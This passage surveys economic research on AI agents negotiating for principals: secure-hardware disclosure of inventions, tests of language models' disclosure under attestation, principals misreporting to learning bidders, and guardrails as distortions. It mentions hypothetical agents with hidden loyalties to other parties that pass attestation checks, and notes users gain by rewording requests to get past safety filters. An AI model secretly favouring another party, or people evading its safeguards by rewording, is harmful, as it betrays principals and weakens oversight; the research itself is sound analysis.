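In their model, an invention is worth ω if the buyer invests in it. Only the inventor knows ω, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. On her own she can earn a fraction α₀ of it. Suppose she discloses a part worth d. If the buyer pays a price P, he gains d − P and she gets P + α₀(ω − d). If he takes the idea without paying, he gains d and she gets α₀(ω − d). He is always better off by P if he doesn't pay, so she discloses nothing and earns α₀ω. With ω = 0.5 and α₀ = 0.2, she earns 0.1 and they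 miss out on another 0.4 between them.

Stephenson and colleagues propose that an inventor and a buyer each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to see inside. The buyer gives his agent a budget. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and the agents bargain over the price. If both accept, the system releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor at the same time. Otherwise it deletes everything, including what the buyer's agent has learned, which a human buyer could not forget in this way.

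The agents split the gain from a deal equally, following the Nash bargaining solution. Without a deal the inventor gets α₀ω and the buyer gets nothing, so the price is θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2. In the example θ is 0.6 and the price is 0.3, so each side gains 0.2 from the deal. Stephenson and colleagues prove that, if the agents are fully aligned and the hardware is secure enough, there is a unique equilibrium in which the inventor discloses everything and the buyer pays this price.

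Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule this out, because the buyer has no private information and the inventor can't exaggerate. She could hide part of her invention, but she can't show one she doesn't have. Once the agents have inspected the invention, both know ω.

The buyer's agent must therefore be good at valuing inventions, as Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They prefer inspection to cryptographic proofs of selected properties because a buyer may not know which properties to ask about. For example, somebody who wants a forklift might buy an elephant because it provably lifts 10,000 pounds and uses very little petrol. An agent that inspected the elephant would presumably notice the mistake, but it might not notice that a new battery chemistry is too expensive to manufacture.

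### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

Because secure hardware sometimes fails, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several providers so that at least k of them would have to collude to recover it. Each colluder would gain ω/k, an equal share of the protected value ω, if undetected and would pay a penalty C if detected. If the probability of detection is q, collusion is unprofitable when (1 − q)ω/k ≤ qC. The hardware can therefore protect a value of at most kqC/(1 − q).

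Stephenson and colleagues estimate this threshold for five providers, three of whom would have to collude. They put the chance of detecting a single breach at 0.5 per cent, and assume that conspiracies are easier to spot than separate breaches, which raises q to 4.4 per cent. They set C at 7.5 billion dollars, a fifth of their estimate of the value of the whole business of selling such hardware services. This gives a threshold of about 1 billion dollars, which would fall to about 340 million if conspiracies were no easier to spot than separate breaches. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc".

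An inventor whose idea is worth more than the threshold can disclose a part worth no more than that and keep the rest. Both sides are still better off than with no deal, but this only works for inventions whose parts have value on their own. A chemical formula, for example, may be worth nothing until the buyer has seen all of it.

### What the hardware proves

If the hardware works, it keeps the inventor's secret from leaking and stops either side from backing out of an agreed exchange. It does not make the agents loyal; Stephenson and colleagues assume loyalty by defining each agent as a program that aims to maximise its own side's payoff, apart from random noise.

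Users check such hardware through remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of what is running inside it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that outsiders can verify that specific code is running in a genuine secure environment, and can compare the AI model's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the one they expect. Suppose an inventor's agent has a hidden tendency to favour buyers who use its developer's other products. It would pass this check every time, because its code and hash would match the expected ones.

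Attestation can still support trust in an agent indirectly. If an auditor has tested a model for loyalty, a matching hash shows that nobody has replaced it since. The inventor then relies on the audit and the hardware. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on such hardware that exploit side effects of computation, such as cache timing and memory access patterns.

### Budget caps and acceptance thresholds

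Stephenson and colleagues also consider agents that make mistakes. The buyer's agent should offer θω, but its offer includes a random error, equally likely to fall anywhere between −E and E. The inventor's agent rejects any offer below θω. If the error is positive, the buyer overpays, but a budget cap limits the payment to θ, the correct price for the most valuable invention. The inventor's agent may also disclose too little, which reduces the gain from the deal but still leaves the inventor better off than staying out.

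With θ = 0.6, the buyer expects to gain from sending an agent if E is below 0.4 without a cap, or below 0.6 with one. Both limits are large, given that the correct price averages only 0.3. The cap helps less when the inventor has a stronger position. With θ = 0.75, it raises the largest tolerable E only from 0.25 to about 0.29.

Stephenson and colleagues also calculate that errors as large as E = 2θ leave the buyer an expected gain of (6 − 11θ)/24, which is positive if θ is below 6/11. They conclude that a buyer can tolerate errors slightly larger than the value of the invention. But θ is always above 1/2 in their bargaining solution, so this conclusion holds only if the inventor could earn less than an eleventh of that value on her own.

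Stephenson and colleagues claim that the cap and the acceptance threshold preserve most of the gains from trade, but this seems too optimistic. Half of all errors are negative, so the inventor's agent rejects half of all offers and half of the possible gains are lost, however small the errors are. If the errors are small, the buyer can fix this by telling his agent to aim slightly above the correct price. With θ = 0.6 and E = 0.05, aiming 0.05 higher saves every deal and raises his expected gain from about 0.09 to 0.15, compared with 0.2 for an agent that makes no errors. For errors as large as 2θ, they find that a small increase helps him only if θ is below 1/2.

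The model covers errors that average out to zero. Stephenson and colleagues argue that a systematic bias would not matter much, because a buyer whose agent overpays can instruct it to pay less. That works if he knows about the bias and the agent follows the instruction. But if the agent secretly favours inventors and always spends the whole budget, a buyer who sets θ = 0.6 pays 0.6 for inventions worth 0.5 on average. He loses an average of 0.1 per deal and would do better not to take part. The budget cap limits his loss on any one deal, but it does not ensure that he gains from delegating.

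The inventor is more exposed, because in the model her own agent applies the acceptance threshold. An agent that favoured buyers could sell the invention for almost nothing, and the hardware would carry out the exchange. She could protect herself by setting a minimum price that the hardware enforces whatever her agent decides. She would have to work out that price before the agents meet, but unlike the buyer, she already knows what the invention is worth.

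### Can language models tell when disclosure is safe?

The efficiency result also requires the inventor's agent to disclose everything when the hardware is secure. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, began to doubt that agents would do this after an experiment with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. When they gave language-model players a confidential channel that erased failed negotiations, the players formed fewer and weaker alliances than before.

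They then tested ten language models as the inventor's agent. A buyer's agent asked for the full technical details of an invention, and a judge model scored how much the reply revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The prompt for the inventor's agent described the secure-hardware scheme and came in four versions. One said that the agent was not running in secure hardware, and another said that it was. In the other two, the agent also had to call a tool that checked the attestation, and the check passed in one version and failed in the other. Each model answered five times for each of ten inventions in each version, for 2,000 runs in all. The table gives the average scores.

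| Model | Told it is not secure | Told it is secure | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
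| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| All models | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Every model disclosed less when the attestation failed, even less than when the prompt described the hardware as insecure. A passing attestation had no consistent effect. Compared with when the prompt only stated that the hardware was secure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed far more, GPT-5.2 hardly changed, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed much less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models reliably detect signs of danger but can't reliably verify safety.

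An inventor's ideal agent would score 1 when the attestation passes and 0 when it fails. GPT-5.2 comes closest to full disclosure when the attestation passes, but it discloses nearly half of the invention after a failed check, when the buyer might take the invention without paying. Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguishes the two cases best. Claude Opus 4.6 discloses little in either case, which would protect the secret but might lose the inventor the sale.

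The scores may make the agents look worse than they are. Bottazzi and Park measured only the first reply, and a seller who holds something back at that stage may disclose it later. The prompt also told agents to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks, so a cautious agent was not disobeying. It is also unclear how much a passing check should count, because the agents ran on ordinary servers and the tool returned a prepared answer, which an attacker who controlled the machine could also arrange.

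In practice, the inventor could verify the attestation herself before she gives her agent the secret, and then tell it to disclose everything. The agent would only have to follow her instruction, without judging whether the hardware was safe. Bottazzi and Park did not test whether the models would follow such an instruction.

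## Whether to tell one's own agent the truth

Even when an agent follows instructions perfectly, its principal has to decide what to tell it. Huang and colleagues assumed that bidders tell their proxies the truth, following a long line of auction research that sets misreporting aside. But a principal can gain by lying to an agent that aims only to serve her, even though accurate information ought to help it do so. Her report can change how other people's agents behave, and her own agent may turn an honest report into a poor bid.

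### Agents that learn from each other

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study principals whose agents play the same game against each other many times. Each principal reports her private information, such as her value for an advertising slot, to her agent once, and the agent then chooses every action. Her payoff is the average over all rounds, calculated from her true information. Since she may misreport, the principals are also playing a game in which their moves are their reports, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game. It is manipulation-free if truthful reporting by everybody is an equilibrium.

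The agents in this model minimise regret. An agent's regret after a thousand auctions is how much more it would have earned by always making the single best bid, chosen in hindsight. A regret-minimising agent's average regret per auction shrinks to zero as the auctions go on. One common method, multiplicative weights, gives each possible bid a weight and picks bids at random in proportion to the weights. After each auction it shifts weight towards the bids that would have earned more. Kolumbus and Nisan cite data from large advertising auctions in which bids are largely consistent with this kind of learning.

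Such an agent is loyal, and in the long run no fixed action would have served its principal noticeably better. The principal may still gain by misleading it. Suppose two firms let their agents decide how much to produce. Each firm's cost is 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus the total output. If both firms report their costs truthfully, each agent produces 1/6 on average, the price is 2/3 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm reports a cost of 3/8 instead, its agent produces 1/4. The lying firm's profit would fall to 1/48 if the rival kept producing 1/6. But the rival's agent responds by reducing its output to 1/8, so the lying firm earns 1/32, more than the 1/36 it earned by telling the truth.

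The agent could not have found this improvement by itself, because it looks for the best response to what the rival's agent does and never overproduces to make the rival cut its output. The principal, who understands how both agents learn, can induce that cut by misreporting its own cost. But the other firm has the same incentive. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, both firms report a cost of 2/5 and each earns only 1/50.

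In other games, misreporting does less harm. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which one principal has a dominant strategy and can still gain by misleading her agent. When both principals misreport as best they can, they end up better off than if both had been honest. In two-player games that resemble matching pennies, a principal can usually gain if only she lies, but when both lie in equilibrium, each gets exactly what she would have gotten if both had been honest.

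### Second-price and first-price auctions

In a companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan apply the model to a long series of auctions for identical items. In second-price auctions, principals can gain by exaggerating to their agents how much they value the items, even though truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction.

Suppose two bidders report values of 1 and 0.5 to agents that use multiplicative weights. The high bidder's agent soon learns to always bid above 0.5. After that, the low bidder's agent loses no matter what it bids, so it never learns to prefer a bid of 0.5 to a lower one. Its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5, and in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation the winner pays only about 0.27 on average.

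Now suppose the bidder who reported 1 lied and her true value is 0.4. If she had reported 0.4, the rival's agent would have learned to outbid hers and she would have got nothing. By reporting 1, she wins nearly every auction and gains about 0.13 each time.

The theorem about truthful bidding still applies to each auction separately. Exaggerating raises her profit only because it changes what the rival's agent learns. If the rival's bids were uniform between 0 and 0.5 whatever she did, bidding 0.4 would earn her 0.16 on average, while exaggerating enough to win every time would earn 0.15.

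In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so the high bidder's agent has a reason to bid as little as it can while still winning. But if its bids fall well below the rival's value, the rival's agent can win at a profit and learns to bid more. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the high bidder wins almost every time and pays roughly the rival's reported value. The proof covers two "mean-based" agents, which hardly ever choose a bid with a clearly worse record than some other bid. It also requires the distribution of bids to converge over time, though Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that multiplicative weights doesn't need this condition.

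For the principals, the outcome of the first-price auction is the same as in a second-price auction with their reports as the bids. The bidder with a value of 0.4 would now pay about 0.5 if she reported 1, so she would lose about 0.1 per auction. Honest reporting is therefore optimal, apart from gains that vanish in the long run, even though people who bid for themselves in a first-price auction shade their bids. In a second-price auction, where people who bid for themselves bid truthfully, principals with these agents may gain by lying to them.

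First-price auctions don't always have this advantage. Kolumbus and Nisan also consider a sale of two advertising slots, one of which gets twice as many clicks as the other, to two bidders with equal values. Each bidder pays her own bid per click. In their analysis of the meta-game, which rests partly on simulations, one principal exaggerates as much as she can and the other reports about 54 per cent of her true value. Together they keep 89 per cent of the total value. The auctioneer gets the other 11 per cent, compared with 31 per cent if both were honest. Each principal would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both do it, both lose money.

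An auctioneer can also change the second-price auction so that losing agents keep learning. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) proposes replacing it, with a small probability, by an auction in which truthful bidding pays more than any other bid by at least some minimum amount. A losing agent then has a reason to bid its principal's reported value. If all the agents are mean-based and regret-minimising, the most a principal can gain by misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions grows.

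### Reporting a budget

Online advertisers often give an automated bidder a budget or a target cost per sale instead of reporting a value, and the bidder wins as much as it can within that limit. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, ask whether advertisers should report these limits truthfully. They assume that whenever a report changes, all the agents quickly reach a new equilibrium.

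In one example, advertisers A and B compete for four slots in separate second-price auctions. A's budget is 20 and B's is 49, and each wants to win as much value as possible within its budget.

| Slot | Value to A | Value to B | Winner if A reports 20 | Winner if A reports 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 | A | A |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | A | A |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | B | A |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | B | B |

Each agent bids the same multiple of its advertiser's value on every slot. If A is honest, there is an equilibrium in which A's agent bids 0.7 times A's values and B's agent bids 0.91 times B's. A wins slots worth 42.1 and pays about 19. If A understates its budget as 10, A's agent bids A's full values instead. Slots 3 and 4 together would now cost B's agent 50, which it can't afford, and it bids very low on slot 3. A then wins the first three slots for 10, which is one more slot than before for about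 half the money.

The honest report also has a better equilibrium, in which A wins the same three slots. For instance, A's agent can bid A's full values while B's agent bids 0.4 times B's values. The lie therefore only guarantees an outcome that A might have got by reporting honestly. This matters because Alimohammadi and colleagues define truthfulness strictly, requiring the worst equilibrium after an honest report to be at least as good as the best one after any lie.

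Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object that nobody with consistent preferences compares reports this way. They propose that a cautious advertiser should compare the worst equilibria of both reports, and an optimistic one the best equilibria. They prove that, by either standard, an advertiser in a second-price auction can't gain by understating its target cost per sale. If agents must bid the same multiple on every slot, the proof covers only two advertisers. The results do not extend to budgets, and the example above fails the cautious comparison because A always wins three slots after reporting 10, as Alimohammadi and colleagues show.

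Alimohammadi and colleagues find that advertisers can gain by misreporting in first-price auctions too, unless the agents bid the same multiple of value on every slot. That is a poor way to bid in a first-price auction, so in this case a less competent agent removes the reason to lie to it. But advertisers might then manipulate the auction in other ways, such as splitting a campaign in two and giving each part a different limit. Alimohammadi and colleagues also show, for two advertisers, that honesty becomes optimal when both value the slots similarly enough, so the incentive to lie should be weaker where competition is intense for every slot.

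### Within-range regret

Dube sets learning aside and treats each proxy as a fixed map π, which turns a report t into a message π(t). If a principal's true type is θ, reporting honestly produces the message π(θ). The reachable set is the set of all messages that some report can produce. Let U(m) be her expected utility from the message m, given her true type and if everyone else reports honestly to their own proxies.

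The proxy's within-range regret is

W = (the largest U(m) among reachable messages) − U(π(θ)).

Her gain from misreporting is

G = (the largest U(π(t)) among possible reports) − U(π(θ)).

Dube's main theorem is that G = W. As t runs through all possible reports, π(t) runs through exactly the reachable messages, so the two maxima are equal. Honest reporting is therefore optimal if and only if it produces the best reachable message.

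This result nearly restates the definitions, and Dube claims little novelty for it as a theorem about manipulation. Its main use is to separate two kinds of regret. A proxy's ordinary regret compares the honest message with the best of all possible messages, including ones that no report would make the proxy send. Within-range regret leaves those messages out, and only it gives the principal a reason to lie. In 60,000 randomly generated games, Dube found that within-range regret was smaller than ordinary regret in 58 per cent of cases.

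Suppose the principal values an object at 200 and faces one rival in a first-price auction, whose bid is uniform between 0 and 300. A bid of b earns her (200 − b)b/300 on average. As in the earlier pay-your-bid auction, the best bid is half her value, or 100, which earns about 33.3. If the proxy bids whatever value she reports, she earns nothing by honestly reporting 200, even when she wins. Reporting 100 instead earns her about 33.3, and this gain is the proxy's within-range regret. The table compares other proxies and the second-price auction.

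| Auction | What the proxy bids | Honest report earns | Best report | Best report earns | Within-range regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | The reported value | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| First-price | Half the reported value | 33.3 | 200 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Second-price | The reported value | 66.7 | 200 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Second-price | Half the reported value | 50.0 | 400 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| First-price | Always 10 | 6.3 | Any | 6.3 | 0 |

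Whether a principal benefits from being honest with her proxy depends on how well the proxy's bidding rule suits the auction. She can't tell whether to be honest if she knows only that the auction is incentive compatible.

Dube calls a proxy "loyal" if it always sends the message that is best for its principal among those it can produce. This definition mixes loyalty with competence. A proxy that aims only to serve its principal, but bids her full value in a first-price auction because its developer misunderstood the rules, would count as disloyal. A proxy that always bids 10 counts as loyal, since no report could make it do better. So does one that always bids 300, even if the auctioneer paid its developer to build it that way and the principal loses 100 in every auction. Dube acknowledges that a constant proxy is useless, and recommends aiming for low ordinary regret together with zero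 within-range regret, which means only that lying to the proxy won't help.

### Rivals that respond

Dube presents Kolumbus and Nisan's reversal between first-price and second-price auctions as a special case of the identity between G and W. But the identity holds the other proxies fixed, which excludes the effect that produces Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price result.

In the earlier example, a bidder has a value of 0.4 and her rival has a value of 0.5. If both report honestly, the rival's agent ends up bidding between 0.4 and 0.5. She can't make a profit against those bids, so her agent's within-range regret is zero and the identity implies that she has nothing to gain by lying. Yet a report of 1 earns her about 0.13 per auction, because the rival's agent then learns to bid differently. The identity still holds if one treats the whole learning process as the mechanism and the reports as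 the messages, but then it means only that she can gain by lying if some lie earns more than the truth.

The same difference explains why the revelation principle doesn't stop the two firms from misreporting their costs. The principle relies on fixed rules that form an equilibrium, whereas the firms' agents find a new equilibrium for each pair of reports. A fixed proxy is a reasonable model for a single sealed bid against strangers, but it omits an important reason to lie when advertisers' agents meet thousands of times a day.

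### The guardrail trilemma

A proxy may also serve its principal badly because somebody has restricted it. Dube models a guardrail as a second map that takes the proxy's chosen message and may replace it with another. The guardrail can remove messages from the reachable set but can't add any.

Suppose the proxy in the first-price example bids half the reported value, which is ideal without a guardrail. The platform then imposes a soft cap that counts a bid above 40 as 40 plus 0.4 of the excess. If the principal honestly reports 200, the proxy bids 100, which counts as 64 and earns about 29.0. If she reports 380, the proxy bids 190, which counts as 100 and earns 33.3. The cap therefore gives her a reason to nearly double her reported value, and she can still make the bid she wanted.

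Dube's trilemma generalises this example. It assumes that, at the principal's true type, exactly one reachable message is best for her before the guardrail applies. A guardrail can then have at most two of these three properties:

- It is binding if an honest report does not produce that best message.
- It is truthful if honest reporting is optimal under the guardrail.
- It is capability-preserving if some report still produces the best message.

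The proof is short. The guardrail adds no new messages, so if the best message is still reachable, it is still the only best one. If honest reporting is also optimal, an honest report must produce that message, so the guardrail isn't binding.

"Binding" has an unusual meaning here, because it describes the result of the honest report, whether or not the guardrail caused that result. A guardrail that does nothing counts as binding if the proxy was already bidding badly. With this definition, the trilemma amounts to little more than the claim that if honesty doesn't get a principal the best result, either a lie would do better or the best result is out of reach.

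In the example, moving the honest bid from 100 to 64 reduces the principal's earnings by about 4.3. Under the soft cap, she can recover all of this by exaggerating. A hard cap at 64 would produce the same honest bid and earnings, but she would have no reason to lie because no report would get her a higher bid. Dube proves that the loss from having the best message out of reach, plus the gain still available from lying, is at least the loss from moving the honest message away from the best one. A designer can therefore choose only how to divide that loss between unreachable messages and incentives to lie.

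A principal might welcome a way around a cap that protects her from her own agent's mistakes. But if the cap is meant to protect other people from her, a soft cap stops protecting them as soon as she learns its formula.

The principal's best report also depends on whether the proxy takes the limit into account when it chooses a bid. Suppose the platform forbids bids strictly between 70 and 120. In one design, the proxy chooses as before and a guardrail then lowers any forbidden bid to 70. An honest report of 200 now leads to a bid of 70, which earns the principal 30.3, but she can report 240 to get a bid of 120, which earns 32.0. In the other design, the proxy chooses the best permitted bid, so an honest report leads to the bid of 120. She still earns less than the 33.3 she would have earned without the limit, but no other report would earn her more. Dube proves that honest reporting is always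 optimal when the proxy optimises within the limit. It may not be when a guardrail adjusts the proxy's choice afterwards.

For a language model, Dube interprets the safety training as the guardrail and the prompt as the report. On this interpretation, users benefit from disguising what they want when a filter blocks a finished answer but would allow the same answer after a differently worded request, but not when the model picks the best permitted answer. The theorem doesn't address how hard the better wording is to find.

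The trilemma applies to one principal at a time, and a guardrail that leaves each principal's best option intact can still make them jointly worse off. In Dube's example, two principals each earn 4 if both choose a risky option, a principal who chooses it alone earns nothing, and the safe option always pays 3. If each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option, the safe one is better. By the trilemma's standard, a guardrail that blocks the risky option therefore harms neither of them, but it rules out the equilibrium in which both take the risk and cuts their best joint payoff from 8 to 6. Second-price auctions avoid this problem if the proxies bid the reported values and the right bids remain reachable, because the principals can restore their dominant bids by inflating their reports.

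### A test on 25 language models

In July 2026, Dube measured within-range regret for 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in the same first-price auction, under the same soft cap. Dube instructed the models to maximise the client's expected surplus but did not mention the cap, which Dube's program applied to each model's bid. Dube tested each model with 25 reported values between 50 and 650, and calculated the client's gain from misreporting for true values of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300.

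With every model, the client could gain on average by exaggerating. For 17 of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average gain was 5.79, about 15 per cent of what the best bids would earn without a cap. The most profitable report averaged 1.76 times the true value.

These 17 results are identical because all 17 models bid half the reported value, up to a maximum of 300. The gain for any model that follows this rule can be calculated from the cap, and Dube uses the shared figure to check the software. The experiment's main finding about the models themselves is that most of them can work out the best bid in a textbook auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest within-range regret, at 2.24, but only because it bid less accurately.

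Dube also recalculated the results with a hard cap of 40. The incentive to exaggerate disappeared for all 25 models, but the clients lost 16.2 on average compared with the best uncapped bids. They would have done better under the soft cap, even by reporting honestly.

In further tests on five of the models, Dube looked for ways to make honesty optimal. One was to tell the model the formula for the cap. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their bids almost perfectly, so clients could gain almost nothing by lying. GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash got the arithmetic wrong and overcorrected, and their within-range regret rose to between 9 and 14.

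The other approach let the model choose from a menu of four permitted bids: a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the reported value. Four models chose half, so their clients did best by being honest. GPT-4o usually chose three quarters, and its clients could gain by understating their values. Dube presents this as evidence that optimising within a limit keeps honesty optimal, but the menu always included the best bid, so it did not restrict a model that chose well. The test shows that most of these models can pick the best bid from a short list, but not how they would choose if that bid were missing.

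The study's main limitation is that Dube imposed the cap, which was not part of any model's safety training. The results therefore don't show whether real safety training gives people a reason to misdescribe what they want. To find out, researchers would have to measure how a model's own refusals change what it does for an honest user, and whether a disguised request would get that user a better result. Dube lists this as an open problem.

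## When a principal prefers an agent with different preferences

A principal may mislead her agent to correct a badly aimed bidding rule, or to change what a rival's agent learns. She can also gain by openly sending an agent whose preferences differ from hers, even if everybody knows what she wants. Economists call this strategic delegation. Cai and Cont (2000), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, credit the idea to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling argued that a bargainer who can't concede is in a strong position, because the other side must accept her terms or lose the deal. A principal who finds it hard to convince others that she will never concede can send an agent who won't.

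### A tougher agent gets a better price

Suppose an object costs a seller 0 and is worth 10 to a buyer, and both know this. The seller tells her agent her cost, and the agent refuses any lower price. The buyer tells his agent his value, and the agent refuses any higher price. The agents see each other's figures and trade at the midpoint of the two figures, or don't trade if the seller's figure is higher.

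If both principals give their agents the true figures, the price is 5. If the seller tells her agent that her cost is 6, the price is 8. The buyer knows that her cost is really 0, but this doesn't help him, because her agent will refuse anything below 6, which leaves only the range from 6 to 10 to divide. He can do the same to her by telling his agent that his value is 4. If both misreport, no price suits both agents, and the principals lose a combined gain of 10. The table gives the seller's gain first.

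| | Buyer's agent told 10 | Buyer's agent told 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent told 0 | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Seller's agent told 6 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the buyer sees the seller's 6 before he instructs his agent, his best reply is to tell it 6 as well. They trade at 6, he gains 4 instead of 2, and the seller can't do better given his figure. The same is true of any price between 0 and 10, so whoever commits first can take nearly everything. A seller who commits her agent to 9.90 leaves the buyer a choice between gaining 0.10 and gaining nothing. The damaging clash happens when each side commits before seeing the other's figure.

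### What the other side has to see

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990), in *Observable Contracts*, assume that the contracts between principals and agents are common knowledge, meaning each side knows both contracts, knows that the other side knows them, and so on. They show that suitable contracts can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is the only equilibrium that does not rely on empty threats. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

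They illustrate this with two firms that choose how much to produce. In the earlier example of such firms, each firm earned 1/36 when both reported honestly to learning agents. If the firms cut their total output from 1/3 to 1/4, each would earn 1/32, and public contracts could hold their agents to the lower output. The outcome is Pareto-optimal only for the principals. Their customers would pay 3/4 per unit instead of 2/3 and would consider the arrangement collusion.

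Hidden contracts are much weaker than visible ones. If the buyer can't see the seller's instructions to her agent, changing them doesn't change what he does, so she wants the agent to make whatever reply is best for her. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, shows that hidden contracts add no Nash equilibrium outcomes that the game without agents doesn't already have. The result requires common knowledge both that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

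Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases, and a contract meant only to motivate the agent can then commit him by accident. Suppose an estate agent keeps a fifth of the price and closing a sale takes work he values at 1, so he won't sell for less than 5. A buyer who knows the usual commission can work this out without reading the contract. An AI agent works without a commission, so this accidental commitment disappears. A model's well-known patterns of behavior might create a similar commitment, provided the principal can't change them with a prompt.

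Even when Katz's result holds, the price depends on what the buyer believes about the agent's orders. Suppose he makes one final offer and believes the seller's agent has orders to refuse anything below 6. He offers 6, and the seller has no reason to change the orders. (A price of 6 is also a Nash equilibrium without an agent, but it rests on an empty threat, since the seller would accept 1 if he offered it.) If he believes there are no such orders, he offers next to nothing, and secret orders to refuse that offer would only lose the seller the sale. The seller can choose between these outcomes by showing him the orders.

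For the commitment to work reliably, the buyer must therefore know the seller's figure before he sets his own. He must also believe that her agent will reject 5.50, even though she would gain from accepting it, and that she won't step in and accept it herself.

### Delegates with interests of their own

Cai and Cont study a seller who hires an intermediary to bargain with a buyer. The intermediary has private information, and the seller has to motivate him. The best contract is linear if it has no effect on the buyer. If it does affect the buyer, the seller can gain substantially by setting a minimum price and paying the intermediary a commission above it.

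A minimum price can prevent worthwhile sales when the seller doesn't know what the buyer will pay. Suppose her cost is still 0, four in five buyers value the object at 10, and the rest value it at 5. Her agent again agrees to a price halfway between the minimum and the buyer's value.

| Minimum price | Price to a buyer with value 10 | Price to a buyer with value 5 | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
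| 0 | 5 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 7.50 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | No sale | 8 |

The principal does best with a minimum of 10, which prevents a fifth of the worthwhile trades. Her agent has followed her instructions exactly, and she is better off than with an agent that knew her true cost, but the two sides together gain less.

How the seller combines the minimum with the commission depends on what the intermediary's effort achieves. Cai and Cont find that if his effort strengthens his bargaining position against the buyer, incentives (the commission) and commitment (the minimum) are substitutes, so she relies more on one when she relies less on the other. If his effort helps him find buyers, the two have no fixed relationship.

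An intermediary who receives an offer just below the seller's minimum has a reason to ask her to lower it. In *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, the intermediary can interrupt the talks to do this, but renegotiating takes time, so the buyer can't rely on it and the seller remains partly committed to her minimum. The seller always gains from delegating if the parties are patient enough, though she gains less in markets where people can search for partners efficiently. AI agents could weaken the commitment because they make searching easier and can ask their principals for new instructions in seconds.

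In *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021), the principal decides in every round whether to use her delegate. For example, a president may negotiate a treaty with a foreign country herself or send a diplomat, and the foreign country makes all the offers. Only the diplomat knows what carrying out the treaty would cost. His own cost rises with the president's but isn't equal to it, and he gains only from a treaty that he concludes himself.

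The president benefits from the diplomat's knowledge of the cost. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the country offers a benefit of 0.5. If the president accepts without knowing the cost, she gains nothing on average. If a diplomat with the same costs accepts for her only when the cost is below 0.5, she gains 0.125 on average. But in Kosterina's equilibria with delay, delegates settle for less than the president would accept herself, so she must weigh better information against worse terms.

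Those equilibria begin with an offer that the diplomat accepts if his cost is low. If he refuses, the country raises its offers only gradually, because the president may lose confidence in him, take over and settle at once. Kosterina attributes the delay to this threat and to a conflict of interest in which the president is keener to settle than the diplomat at some costs and less keen at others. The president gets all the benefit of delegating at the start, so she gains nothing by keeping a diplomat who is still negotiating after a long time.

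Kosterina also finds that the president would do better if she could commit to delegating permanently. In the equilibria with delay, the foreign country gains when the president's and the diplomat's interests are more closely aligned, so an opponent may welcome an agent that is better aligned with its principal. A user who can take over from her AI agent at any moment is in a similar position to the president. Being able to take over protects her from the agent's mistakes, but the other side may hold back its best offer in the hope of dealing with her directly.

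### Making a clash harmless

Tough agents do the most harm to their principals when both sides send them. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for instructions that reduce this harm without anyone having to predict how the agents will bargain. By default, each principal tells a trusted representative to play the game as well as possible. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to these instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as under the default.

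In the main example, two countries claim a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand or yield the desert and whether to raise an army. A country that arms against an unarmed rival gets 5 and the rival loses 5, so both arm by default. The countries could instead forbid their commissions to raise an army and tell them to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war.

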